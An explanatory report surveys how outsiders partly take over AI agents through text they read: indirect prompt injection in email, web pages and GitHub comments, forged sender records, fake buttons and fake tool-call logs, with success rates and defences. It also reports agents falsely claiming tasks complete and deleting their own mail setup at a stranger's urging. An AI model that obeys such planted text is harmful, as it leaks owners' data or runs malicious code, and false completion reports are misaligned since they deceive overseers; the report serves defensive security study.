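# Partial takeover of AI-operated systems through the information their agents read

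## What it means to take over a system through what its agents read

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. People now give agents mailboxes, calendars, code repositories and whole servers to look after. Much of what an agent reads in this work comes from people other than its owner, including web pages, incoming email, error logs, shared documents and messages from other agents. Everything an agent reads, including its own stored notes, makes up its information environment. Someone who can write to that environment can sometimes steer what the agent does with its accounts and access rights. The outsider then controls part of a system without having broken into it. Security researchers call the main technique indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in outside material so that an agent that reads it acts against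 its user's intention.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The program first combines the model's input into one long text, called the context, which includes the developer's rules, the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, and stored notes. The model then writes its next step, usually a tool call such as opening a page or sending a message. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats with the longer context until the model outputs that the task is finished or the program stops it.

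Write I for the instructions, M for the stored notes, a₁, a₂, … for the tool calls and o₁, o₂, … for their results. The model chooses call number t from the context

cₜ = (I, M, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

The owner and the developer write I, and outsiders write parts of many of the o's. The choice of aₜ has to depend on the whole of cₜ, because an agent that ignored what it read would be useless for any task that involves reading.

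Suppose an owner asks an agent to go through the morning's email and pay the invoices that are due. The agent opens a supplier's invoice and calls the payment tool with the amount and account number it finds there. It is right to use these details, even though they came from outside. Now suppose a stranger emails to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives the stranger's own account number. The agent may send the next payment to that account. The agent's loop handles both payments the same way, by using text from a message as the details of a tool call.

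*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents under attack in a live laboratory deployment, concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug. Agents process both instructions and data as tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates, in a single context, and the paper says this makes the two "fundamentally indistinguishable". That is probably too strong as a description of how agents behave. Developers label which parts of the context come from a user and which from a tool, and train models to weigh them differently. One agent in the study refused more than fourteen variants of a request that carried fake authority tags. The claim is more defensible as a statement about what can be guaranteed, because the labels are also tokens and a model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail.

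### Permissions and memory

How much harm a bad tool call can do depends on the agent's permissions, meaning the actions its accounts and credentials allow. The tool usually checks these permissions. A mail server, for example, verifies the agent's password and sends the message, but has no record of which sentence in the agent's context led to the call. An outsider who influences the call can therefore act with the permissions the owner gave the agent.

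Through persistent memory, the files or records that an agent writes and reads again in later sessions, what an agent reads in one session can affect what it does in another. Shapira and colleagues document in detail the workings of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging channels, tools and scheduled tasks on a machine the owner controls. On every turn, OpenClaw loads into the context plain text files containing the agent's persona, its operating instructions, notes on its tools and a profile of its user. A separate file holds long-term facts and preferences, and daily logs hold running notes. Before OpenClaw compresses a context that has grown too long, it runs a silent extra turn that prompts the agent to write down whatever should be kept. The agent can edit all of these files, including its operating instructions.

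In the notation above, text that arrives on Monday as a result o can turn up on Tuesday in M, and even in I, where it stands beside the owner's rules. OpenClaw can also start a turn with no human present, by default every thirty minutes, to have the agent work through a checklist that it may have written itself. (In practice the agents in the study seldom set up such routines unless told to, and people initiated most of what they did.)

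### Exploits, jailbreaks and poisoned training data

Several other attacks can have a similar result but call for different defences. A software exploit uses a programming error to make a computer do something its programmers ruled out, often to run the attacker's own code. A stolen password lets the attacker log in as someone else. Fixing the error or changing the password blocks that method of entry. An attack that works by getting an agent to act on a stranger's email needs neither a programming error nor a stolen password. Every program works as designed, and the logs show permitted calls from the agent's account. An attacker can also combine these methods. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a security analysis of AI systems that carry out test attacks on computer networks, describes an attacker who gets code running on one worker component and moves from there to the component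 that directs the others. Once the attacker's code is running, the attack no longer depends on how the model responds to a text.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade a model to break its developer's safety rules, usually to get an answer the rules forbid. Indirect prompt injection makes the user the victim, and the action it causes may be ordinary. Forwarding an email breaks no safety rule, for example, but it can be harmful when an attacker prompts it and chooses the recipient. The two categories can overlap. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreak text that an outsider leaves in an external resource, where it lies dormant until an agent loads it.

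Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker gets material into the text from which the model learns. The resulting tendency stays in the model's parameters wherever it is deployed. Text that an agent only reads while working doesn't change the parameters. Deleting that text, both from the page and from any notes the agent took, ends its influence, though it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Researchers also speak of "poisoning" an agent's memory or the document collection it searches, which can confuse newcomers because both are part of the information environment rather than the training data. Shapira and colleagues note that their cases involved no poisoned training data and no technically sophisticated infrastructure; the researchers who played the attackers mostly just wrote to the agents.

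### The confused deputy

In computer security, this kind of failure was called a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory. The engineers wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

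Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy says it became wrong when the engineers added the licence. From then on the compiler served what he calls "two masters". It ran with authority from both the customer who started it and the company that had licensed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file.

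Hardy describes problems with the obvious fixes. If the compiler refused every file name in the system directory, it would also refuse legitimate requests. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a file. Tymshare added a system call that let the program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. If customers must supply a capability instead of just a file name, they can't give the compiler access that they don't have themselves.

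An agent is a deputy with a much wider range of tasks. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a company that sells security tools, predicts that agents on the web will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and again recommends capabilities. The analogy is good but inexact. Hardy's compiler had two fixed jobs, so a programmer could decide in advance which authority to use for each. An agent works out its jobs as it runs, from the text in its context. The Tymshare customer also supplied only a file name, for an operation the compiler was going to perform anyway, whereas text on a web page may lead an agent to choose the operation as well. And the customer was entitled to run the compiler, while the author of a web page can influence an agent without any authorization from its owner.

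### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, lists "partial system takeover" in its abstract among the behaviours observed. The study supplies many of the best-documented cases of outsiders directing agents, so its design matters.

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, each with a human owner who configured it and held administrative control. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, which ran around the clock, and communicated over email and Discord, a group chat service. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted shell access, so they could run any command on their machines, and some also had full administrator rights. No rule limited their tool use.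 Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them, mostly as non-owners, who could reach an agent but had no authority over it. The paper reports eleven case studies, one of which took place after the two weeks, and five other episodes that did not go as the researchers had hypothesised, mostly failed attacks.

Those numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one counterexample, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one found a way that worked. The cases also can't be used to rank the two models, because the Kimi agents and the Claude agents ran on different servers, with different owners and visitors.

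The other limit is realism, because the study went against OpenClaw's security advice. That advice says the agents are not meant for use by several people and that untrusted parties should not get direct access to channels such as Discord. The study allowed both, and also removed default restrictions on the agents. A later version of the paper acknowledges this and calls the result a "homebrewed" system. Following the advice would have closed the route that most of the attacks took, although outsiders could still have reached the agents through email and the open web. The study is therefore good evidence of what agents do when an outsider's words reach them with few barriers, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that happens to a careful owner.

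### A working definition and four measures

Shapira and colleagues use the phrase "partial system takeover" only in the abstract and never define it. In the body of the paper, they describe a "full compromise" of one agent's identity and governance and, in another case, a non-owner's "high degree of agency" over an agent. This report therefore uses a working definition, in which a partial takeover occurs when an outsider decides some of a system's actions through permissions the outsider does not hold, while the rest of the system still serves the owner.

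An outsider "decides" what an agent does when the outsider's text causes an action that the outsider chose and that the owner would have refused on learning where it came from. A restaurant that changes the opening hours on its website will change when an agent books a table, but no owner would mind, because the agent read the page to learn the hours. This test has borderline cases. Franklin and colleagues count it as manipulation when someone fills a page with phrases like "the industry-standard solution" to tilt an agent's summary, and plenty of ordinary advertising does the same. The condition about permissions is easier to apply. Getting an agent to recite a public web page takes over nothing, since the outsider could have opened the page.

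Takeovers that meet the definition still differ greatly in which permissions the outsider gains, how reliably, for how long, and whether anyone notices.

The permissions in *Agents of Chaos* range from listing a directory, which agents did for almost anyone, to deleting an agent's memory files and reassigning administrative access to an impostor. They cannot exceed what the owner has granted. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* calls control "unbounded" when no guardrail limits it, for instance when nothing prevents the agent from sending traffic to any outside address.

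Researchers usually report an attack's reliability as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark in which simple injections partly commandeered web agents in up to 86% of scenarios, while the attackers achieved their full goals much less often. The number of tries also matters. If a planted text works with probability p each time an agent reads it, independently of the other readings, the chance of at least one success in n readings is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 20, that is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who sees the refusals can succeed more often than the formula implies. In *Agents of Chaos*, one non-owner planted rules in a shared document and got compliance roughly half the time,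 but he reworded the rules after each refusal and eventually got compliance every time.

A takeover can last for a single tool call, for the rest of a session, or indefinitely if the text gets into persistent memory. Its duration need not match its depth. One agent took the drastic step of wiping its own local email setup at a non-owner's urging, but the owner found out and reinstalled it. A line in a file that loads on every turn may do less damage on any given day but stay in force until somebody reads the file.

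The fourth measure is whether anybody notices the takeover, and it has the least data. The unwanted actions appear in the logs under the agent's name, among hundreds that the owner wanted. Asking the agent is of limited help, because in several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

### Six classes of trap

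Franklin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, classify hostile material by the part of the agent's operation it targets. Content injection traps target perception, using commands that a program parses but human visitors to the page never see. Semantic manipulation traps influence the agent's reasoning through slanted or misleading material that contains no overt commands. Cognitive state traps corrupt what an agent remembers or learns from, such as its notes or the documents it searches. Behavioural control traps explicitly command the agent to act, for example to find private data and send it out. Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to one another, for example with a false signal that sends them all after the same scarce resource. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person who supervises it.

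The classes overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven. The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as a more theoretical attack surface, expected to emerge as agents spread. But Franklin wrote on social media that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. Both can be true, since a proof of concept may only show that an attack works in a laboratory. Other researchers have begun to build tests on the scheme. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark for attacks spread over several sessions, turns four of the six classes into test categories and assigns the other two to categories it already had.

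Not every trap produces a partial takeover. A thousand agents that rush to buy the same thing on a false rumour may each be doing what their owners asked, if foolishly. Attacks that do borrow an owner's permissions fall into two kinds, which cut across the six classes. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) separates work on instructions hidden in retrieved content from work that "compromises what an agent perceives rather than what it is told to do". An outsider can give the agent an order, or can give it a false picture of the world so that it does what the outsider wants while following its owner's order.

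## How text on a page becomes an order to an agent

An outsider's order works only if the agent treats it as an order. In instruction injection, the form of indirect prompt injection that researchers have studied most, the agent reads a piece of outside data and acts on it as if it belonged to its instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express this in a formula:

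LLM(I, (Dₜ, Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ Dₐ, (Dₜ, Dᵤ))

LLM( ) is a call to the model, which returns tool calls or a final answer. I is the instructions, as before, and everything else in the context is data. Dₜ is trusted data, which the tools or the agent program generate themselves, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to a message. Dᵤ is untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the message's subject and body. Dₐ is the attacker's text, and ‖ means that one text is embedded in another. The left side of the formula has the attacker's text in the untrusted data, where the attacker put it, and the right side has it among the instructions. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output either way.

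The formula describes a successful attack and is not a law of how models behave. When an attack fails, the two sides differ: the model would follow the text if the owner typed it, but merely mentions it, or ignores it, when it turns up in an email. The owner's request also remains in I on both sides. Choi and colleagues describe the agent as doing the attacker's task instead of the owner's, but nothing in the formula rules out doing both, and an agent that does both gives its owner less reason to suspect anything. (Their own subject is agent data injection, in which the attacker's text passes for trusted data and the agent goes on following its owner's order.)

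### One message to a mail assistant

Suppose an assistant is allowed to read its owner's mail, search the owner's files and send mail from the owner's address. An attacker has none of these permissions and can only send the assistant one message. The message contains a few ordinary sentences about a late delivery, followed by instructions to find the customer list and email it to an address the attacker controls. The owner then asks the assistant to summarize the new mail, which includes this message.

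| Step | What enters the context | Permission used | Where the attack could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner asks for a summary | The owner's request, beside the developer's rules and the tool descriptions | None | The owner asks for something that doesn't involve this message |
| 2. The assistant opens the mailbox | Twelve new messages, including the attacker's | Read mail | A spam filter or an injection detector removes the message |
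| 3. The assistant searches for the customer list | The customer list | Search files | The model treats the passage as something to summarise, or the search finds nothing |
| 4. The assistant sends the list | A notice that the mail has gone out | Send mail | The model gets the address or the content wrong, or the mail tool asks the owner to confirm |
| 5. The assistant writes the summary | Nothing new from outside | None | The owner notices the sent message, though by then the list has gone |

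Step 2 is proper because the owner asked for it. The takeover begins at step 3, when the assistant follows the attacker's text in choosing which file to look for. The attacker doesn't see any of these steps, only whether the customer list arrives.

The damage depends on how the permissions combine. An assistant that could only read mail might give its owner a distorted summary, but it would have no tool for sending anything to the attacker. If it could also send mail, the attacker could obtain the other eleven messages. The file search extends the attack to documents that nobody emailed. Data can also leave without a mail tool. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of a since-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes an email that led Copilot to put an image in its answer. The image's web address contained the private data, so the user's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image.

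A public contest gives some idea of where such attacks fail. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send a specified message to a specified address. They could not see the assistant's output, but they learned which stages each attempt had passed. In the main phase, which ended in February 2025, they made about 371,000 submissions against Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. The assistant retrieved the attacker's email 362,000 times, and the contest's defences missed 180,000 of those emails. Only 7,200 of the missed emails produced a call to the mail tool. Of these calls, 6,100 had the right address, and 3,000 of those also had the right content, which is under 1% of all submissions.

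The emails that the defences caught were much more effective than those they missed. Of about 183,000 caught, some 34,000 produced a call to the mail tool, and 21,400 of those calls were correct in every detail. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because text explicit enough to make the model act is also easier to recognise as an attack.

The 1% understates a determined attacker's chance of success, because participants could try as often as they liked and many submissions were presumably drafts. In the level closest to the mail assistant, participants had to extract a profit forecast from another email. Of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually succeeded when a text classifier was the only defence, and 17% when all the defences ran together.

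### The origin of the idea

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection", and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

Researchers built mock applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They prepared all the content, and the tools could not reach real systems. In one demonstration, a mail assistant read a planted message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them.

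Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They hid text in parts of a web page that visitors don't see. One hidden text told the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about his plans and work. When he claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. The attacker needed to supply only the goal, since the hidden text hadn't specified any of these questions.

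Bing Chat also ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed such text when it came from a page, because its filter checked only what users typed. The same text could therefore achieve more when planted on a page than when typed by a user. Choi and colleagues' formula leaves this out because it describes the model and not the filters around it.

These demonstrations were mostly on mock systems and did not measure how often the attacks would succeed. They did show that someone with little technical skill could carry out the attack on a product already in public use.

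### Where outsiders can write

Greshake and colleagues distinguish text placed where an agent may retrieve it from text sent to a chosen target. Attacks through web pages are mostly of the first kind. Anyone can publish a page, and on sites with reviews or comments, anyone with an account can add text to someone else's page. Agents read these pages to answer questions, compare products or summarise articles. An attacker can't easily choose which agent will read a page, but can choose the page's subject and use ordinary search engine optimisation to move it up the results.

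An attacker can use email to target a chosen victim, since anyone who knows an address can write to it. The victim's assistant reads the message to sort the mailbox, draft a reply or answer a question that the message seems relevant to. The attack can work without the owner seeing the planted text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent that used visually hidden text in an email sent to a connected Gmail account.

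Calendar entries are similar, since anyone who can send the owner an invitation can write its title and description. An assistant reads these to report on the day ahead or find a free hour. There is less published evidence for this channel than for email. In the best-known example, Nassi and colleagues (2025) showed that an emailed invitation could let an attacker locate a person, extract data and turn on a boiler.

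Coding agents read text from several kinds of outsiders. On a public GitHub project, strangers can report problems, comment on other people's reports and propose changes with a description attached. Agents read all of this to find out what is broken and how to fix it. They also read comments inside the software packages a project uses, which the packages' authors control. Greshake and colleagues were able to influence the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, by planting text in such a comment, but the effect weakened considerably inside larger programs.

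Anyone with editing rights can add text to an organisation's shared documents, and so, in effect, can anyone whose files the organisation accepts. An agent reads these documents because they contain the material for its task. The Record, reporting on a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The employer can't refuse files from strangers without giving up the screening itself.

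A tool's publisher writes a description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes, and the model uses this description to decide when to call it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, that attackers can insert or alter such descriptions to steer agents towards malicious tools. Choi and colleagues assume honest tools and count their descriptions as part of the instructions, I. A hostile description would therefore be among the instructions from the start. But the attacker has to get a tool installed first, which is harder than sending an email.

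### From a forum post to a prepared site

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, used the web channel against commercial agents. Their attack has four steps:

1. The user gives the agent an ordinary errand, such as buying a product, and the agent looks for information on a familiar site.
2. The agent finds a post by the attacker, with a link and a line telling it to complete the user's request at the linked site.
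3. The agent follows the link to a site that the attacker has prepared.
4. Text on that site tells the agent to do something harmful, such as entering payment details in a form.

The forum post contains little that a moderator would object to, because the harmful instructions are on the other site. Li and colleagues posted on Reddit. For the payment attack, they invented a refrigerator brand so that their posts could appear in searches without affecting real shoppers.

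The researchers tested two web-browsing agents, MultiOn and Anthropic's Computer Use. MultiOn went offline before they began measuring success rates, so all the rates are for Computer Use. Once it had reached the post, the agent gave away card numbers and addresses in ten out of ten trials. It also downloaded and ran a file in ten out of ten, although the researchers had deliberately made the site look suspicious. In another ten trials, it emailed the user's parent from the user's own account every time, asking for money or card details. The plainest posts worked best.

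Ten trials are a small sample, and an attack with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed in all ten about 3% of the time. The trials also began with the agent already at the post, so the rates don't account for the chance that an agent never finds it. Li and colleagues also ran the complete attack, but they avoided posting on busy pages, where real users would have seen it. Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker can make planted text more likely to be found. They added one doctored document, which claimed to offer the best recipe for a chemical, to a collection of more than 10,000. PaperQA, an agent that searches scientific literature, retrieved the doctored document in all 100 trials in which they asked for the best recipe.

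When Li and colleagues gave the agent the link to the malicious site directly, instead of through a post on a trusted site, the payment attack failed in all ten trials. It had succeeded ten times with the post. They conclude that the attack depends on the trust agents place in established platforms. The difference is too large to be chance, but giving the link directly removed both the trusted site and the post's claim that following the link would fulfil the user's request. Putting the same post on an unknown site would have separated the two effects.

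These results are all for systems from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic introduced Computer Use in October 2024 and has released several generations of models since then, so the counts can't be used as rates for its current agents.

### Why there is no firm boundary

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

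*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 NCSC post, explains that this remedy doesn't work for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The NCSC thinks it quite possible that programmers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can SQL injection.

Developers rely instead on labels that mark each part of the context with its source, or role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, represent these roles internally. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which label a text carried. The training texts were identical under every label, so the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When they relabelled real users' messages as tool output, the probe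 still gave a 76% to 88% probability, depending on the model, that the messages were user text. The models seem to represent text that sounds like a user's in much the same way as text labelled as a user's.

Ye and colleagues wrapped a single command, to upload a private file, in 212 framings and hid it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored it as least like user text, and 70% when the probe scored it as most like user text.

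Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. Yet in another of their experiments, standard injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one. They attribute these refusals to the models having memorised familiar attacks. Their evidence is fairly good. When they added forged reasoning in the style of the model's own, success rose to between 56% and 70%, although the text still arrived with a tool's label. It is not yet known whether larger models represent roles more cleanly.

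Even a model that always knew where a text came from would have to decide when to act on it. Owners often want an agent to act on what other people write, and ordinary email is full of requests. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version the sender falsely claimed that the assistant was already authorised to reply, and in the other the sender made an ordinary request or invitation. The user had asked only for a summary, so the right response was to send nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of the others. The claim made little difference because the model already went beyond its user's request half the time without it.

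A rule against acting on email would prevent those replies, but it would also stop legitimate work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a request for a travel refund in which the sender says the head of department has approved it. If the agent ignores such requests, it will never process a valid refund, but if it accepts the statement, anyone who makes the same claim can get paid. The right response depends on whether the head of department really approved the refund, which the agent can't tell from the email alone.

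## False claims about who is speaking and who is in charge

If the request for a travel refund had come from the head of department's own address, the agent would have had a good reason to pay it. Agents often have to rely on facts such as who sent a message, who maintains a software project or who runs a company. An attacker who can falsify one of these facts can exploit the owner's existing instructions without adding new ones. For example, if the owner has told the agent to pay whatever the head of department approves, the agent follows that instruction for an attacker posing as the head of department.

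### A forged sender

A mail tool typically passes messages to the model in JSON, a text format that separates data with quotation marks, colons and curly braces. Each email becomes a record with named fields for its ID, sender, subject and body. Only punctuation separates the trusted fields, such as the sender, from the subject and body, which an outsider can write.

In agent data injection, the attacker imitates this punctuation. Choi and colleagues give the example of an email whose body contains what looks like the end of one email and the start of another, with Alice's address in the sender field. The mail service has delivered a single email, from the attacker, but the model reads two, and the second seems to come from Alice. In the notation of the previous section, a successful attack has the form

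LLM(I, (Dₜ, Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ)) ≈ LLM(I, (Dₜ ‖ Dₐ, Dᵤ))

The left side is the same as for instruction injection. On the right side, the attacker's text Dₐ is now part of the trusted data Dₜ instead of the instructions I, so the agent keeps doing what its owner asked. If the owner told it to send Alice whatever files she needs, it sends the files requested in the forged email.

An ordinary program would not mistake text in the body of an email for a second email. When a tool writes an email into JSON, it puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body. A parser, a program that splits JSON into fields by fixed rules, treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text, so it finds only one email. A language model instead infers the structure of its context from what is probable. If the body contains familiar field names in the usual order, with nearly correct punctuation, the model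 may read them as a separate email record despite the backslashes.

The imitation can be rough. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Choi and colleagues succeeded in 41.8% of attempts using escaped quotation marks, 43.3% using curly ones, and 38.8% using dollar signs instead. The overall structure mattered more. Across the six models they tested, a complete fake record worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, while fake fields that didn't form a valid record worked in 11.8% to 20.0%.

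The researchers also forged senders in ChatGPT and Claude, two commercial assistants that were each connected to an email account. When the user asked who had sent the message, the assistant named the forged sender. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made a similar mistake when it summarised a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. An ordinary member had posted a message containing a fake message from the channel's administrator, and the agent attributed its contents to the administrator.

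These demonstrations end with a wrong name in an answer, which is not yet a partial takeover. The harm that follows depends on what the owner has authorized the named person to do. If an owner tells an agent to handle whatever the finance director asks for, anyone who can pass as the finance director has, in effect, the same access.

### Forged buttons, maintainers and reviews

Choi and colleagues' attacks on browser and coding agents did cause harmful actions. A browser agent usually works from a simplified, numbered list of the buttons, links and text on a page. To click on an item, the model outputs its number, and the agent program looks up the real item. On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review containing a fake list entry. The entry described a "Read More" button but had the number of the "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the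 agent tried to open the rest of this one and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three number the items on a page in order, so an attacker can predict a button's number. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives each item a random code when it loads the page.

The researchers gave the coding agents a request that a careful developer might make, which was to apply only the fix suggested by the project's maintainer, because anyone can comment on a public GitHub project. The attacker's comment contained a fake comment from a maintainer, recommending a command that installed a malicious package. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the fake comment as the maintainer's advice and ran the command.

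The same three agents also accepted a false record of their own actions. A developer asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. In the change's description, the attacker had written a fake tool call and result, imitating the format in which real ones appear in the agent's context. They showed the agent fetching the new code and receiving something harmless. The agent concluded that it had already read the code, so it approved and merged the real, malicious change without ever opening it.

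Most of these agents ask for permission before they act, but their requests give the owner little information for deciding. Claude in Chrome displayed a message that it wanted to click on the site, without naming the button. Claude Code asked to install the package "as suggested by maintainer", repeating the attacker's false claim to the owner. Choi and colleagues expect that users would probably approve. That is plausible, but they report no test with real users.

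### Tests on six models

To measure how often models misread these boundaries, the researchers wrote 157 test cases based on emails, calendars, shared files, GitHub discussions, paper reviews and web pages. The models had to answer simple questions such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model returned the forged data.

| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web page data |
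|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The rates for JSON are all within 12 points of one another. Google's larger model did 12 points better than its smaller one, Anthropic's did 3 points better, and OpenAI's did slightly worse. The rates for web pages vary much more. The attacks could do so well there partly because the browser agents don't escape text from the page, so the attacker can use the real markers for a button instead of an imitation. The fake entry then has the same form as a genuine one, and to detect it the model would have to notice that two buttons share a number.

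All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, which may do better or worse. The figures also count cases of misread data, not harmful actions. Misreading a sender's name does no damage if the model's task doesn't depend on the name.

### Why the usual defences miss it

Choi and colleagues then compared the two forms of injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They tested GPT-5.2 with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections and 108 data injections they wrote themselves. Without added defences, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. With the defences, instruction injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, and data injections between 0% and 50.0%.

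| Defence | How it works | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares the agent's actions with the owner's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans its steps before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Each field name ends in a code the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
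| CaMeL without policies | One model chooses the actions, and another with no tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit the agent's tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of one piece of data on another | 0% |

Most of these defences are designed for attacks that contain an order or change the agent's task. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contain no commands. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through, since an agent told to pay the bills is still doing that task when it pays the wrong person. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so the human might well have looked in the wrong place.

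Strict CaMeL stopped every data injection, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. The normal version might have done better than 23.1% without a bug the researchers found, which made it lose track of where some data came from. Random field names preserved most of the agent's usefulness, at 83.3%, but failed when the agent processed a whole list. For example, the agent still included a fake payment when it totaled a transaction history, even though the payment's fields lacked the right code.

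The comparison between 0.2% and 49.1% probably overstates how much harder data injection is to resist. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train their models against attacks like those it contains. Choi and colleagues' attacks were new, and Ye and colleagues found that models resisted familiar injections much better than novel ones. The difference may therefore shrink as developers add forged data to their training. Prompt Guard's complete failure is at least consistent with this, because its developers trained it to find commands.

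All these attacks depend on the attacker knowing the format in which the agent receives its data. Attackers can often learn it by reading the code of an open-source agent, or by running a commercial one on their own machine and looking at what its tools return. They are less certain to learn a format that exists only on a company's servers, as with the emails in ChatGPT and Claude and the records of tool calls in the coding agents. Choi and colleagues obtained those formats by jailbreaking the models, which they acknowledge isn't guaranteed to work. The attacks also succeeded with inexact punctuation, so an attacker doesn't need to know the format exactly, but still needs the right fields.

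The researchers reported the flaws to all four developers before submitting their paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi and colleagues don't describe any fixes.

### A copied display name

Impersonation can also be as simple as changing a display name. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner took control of the agent Ash this way on Discord. Discord delivered the name in the proper field, so the attacker did not fake any boundary between fields. But any Discord user can choose a display name, so it is untrusted data even though it looks like a fact about the sender.

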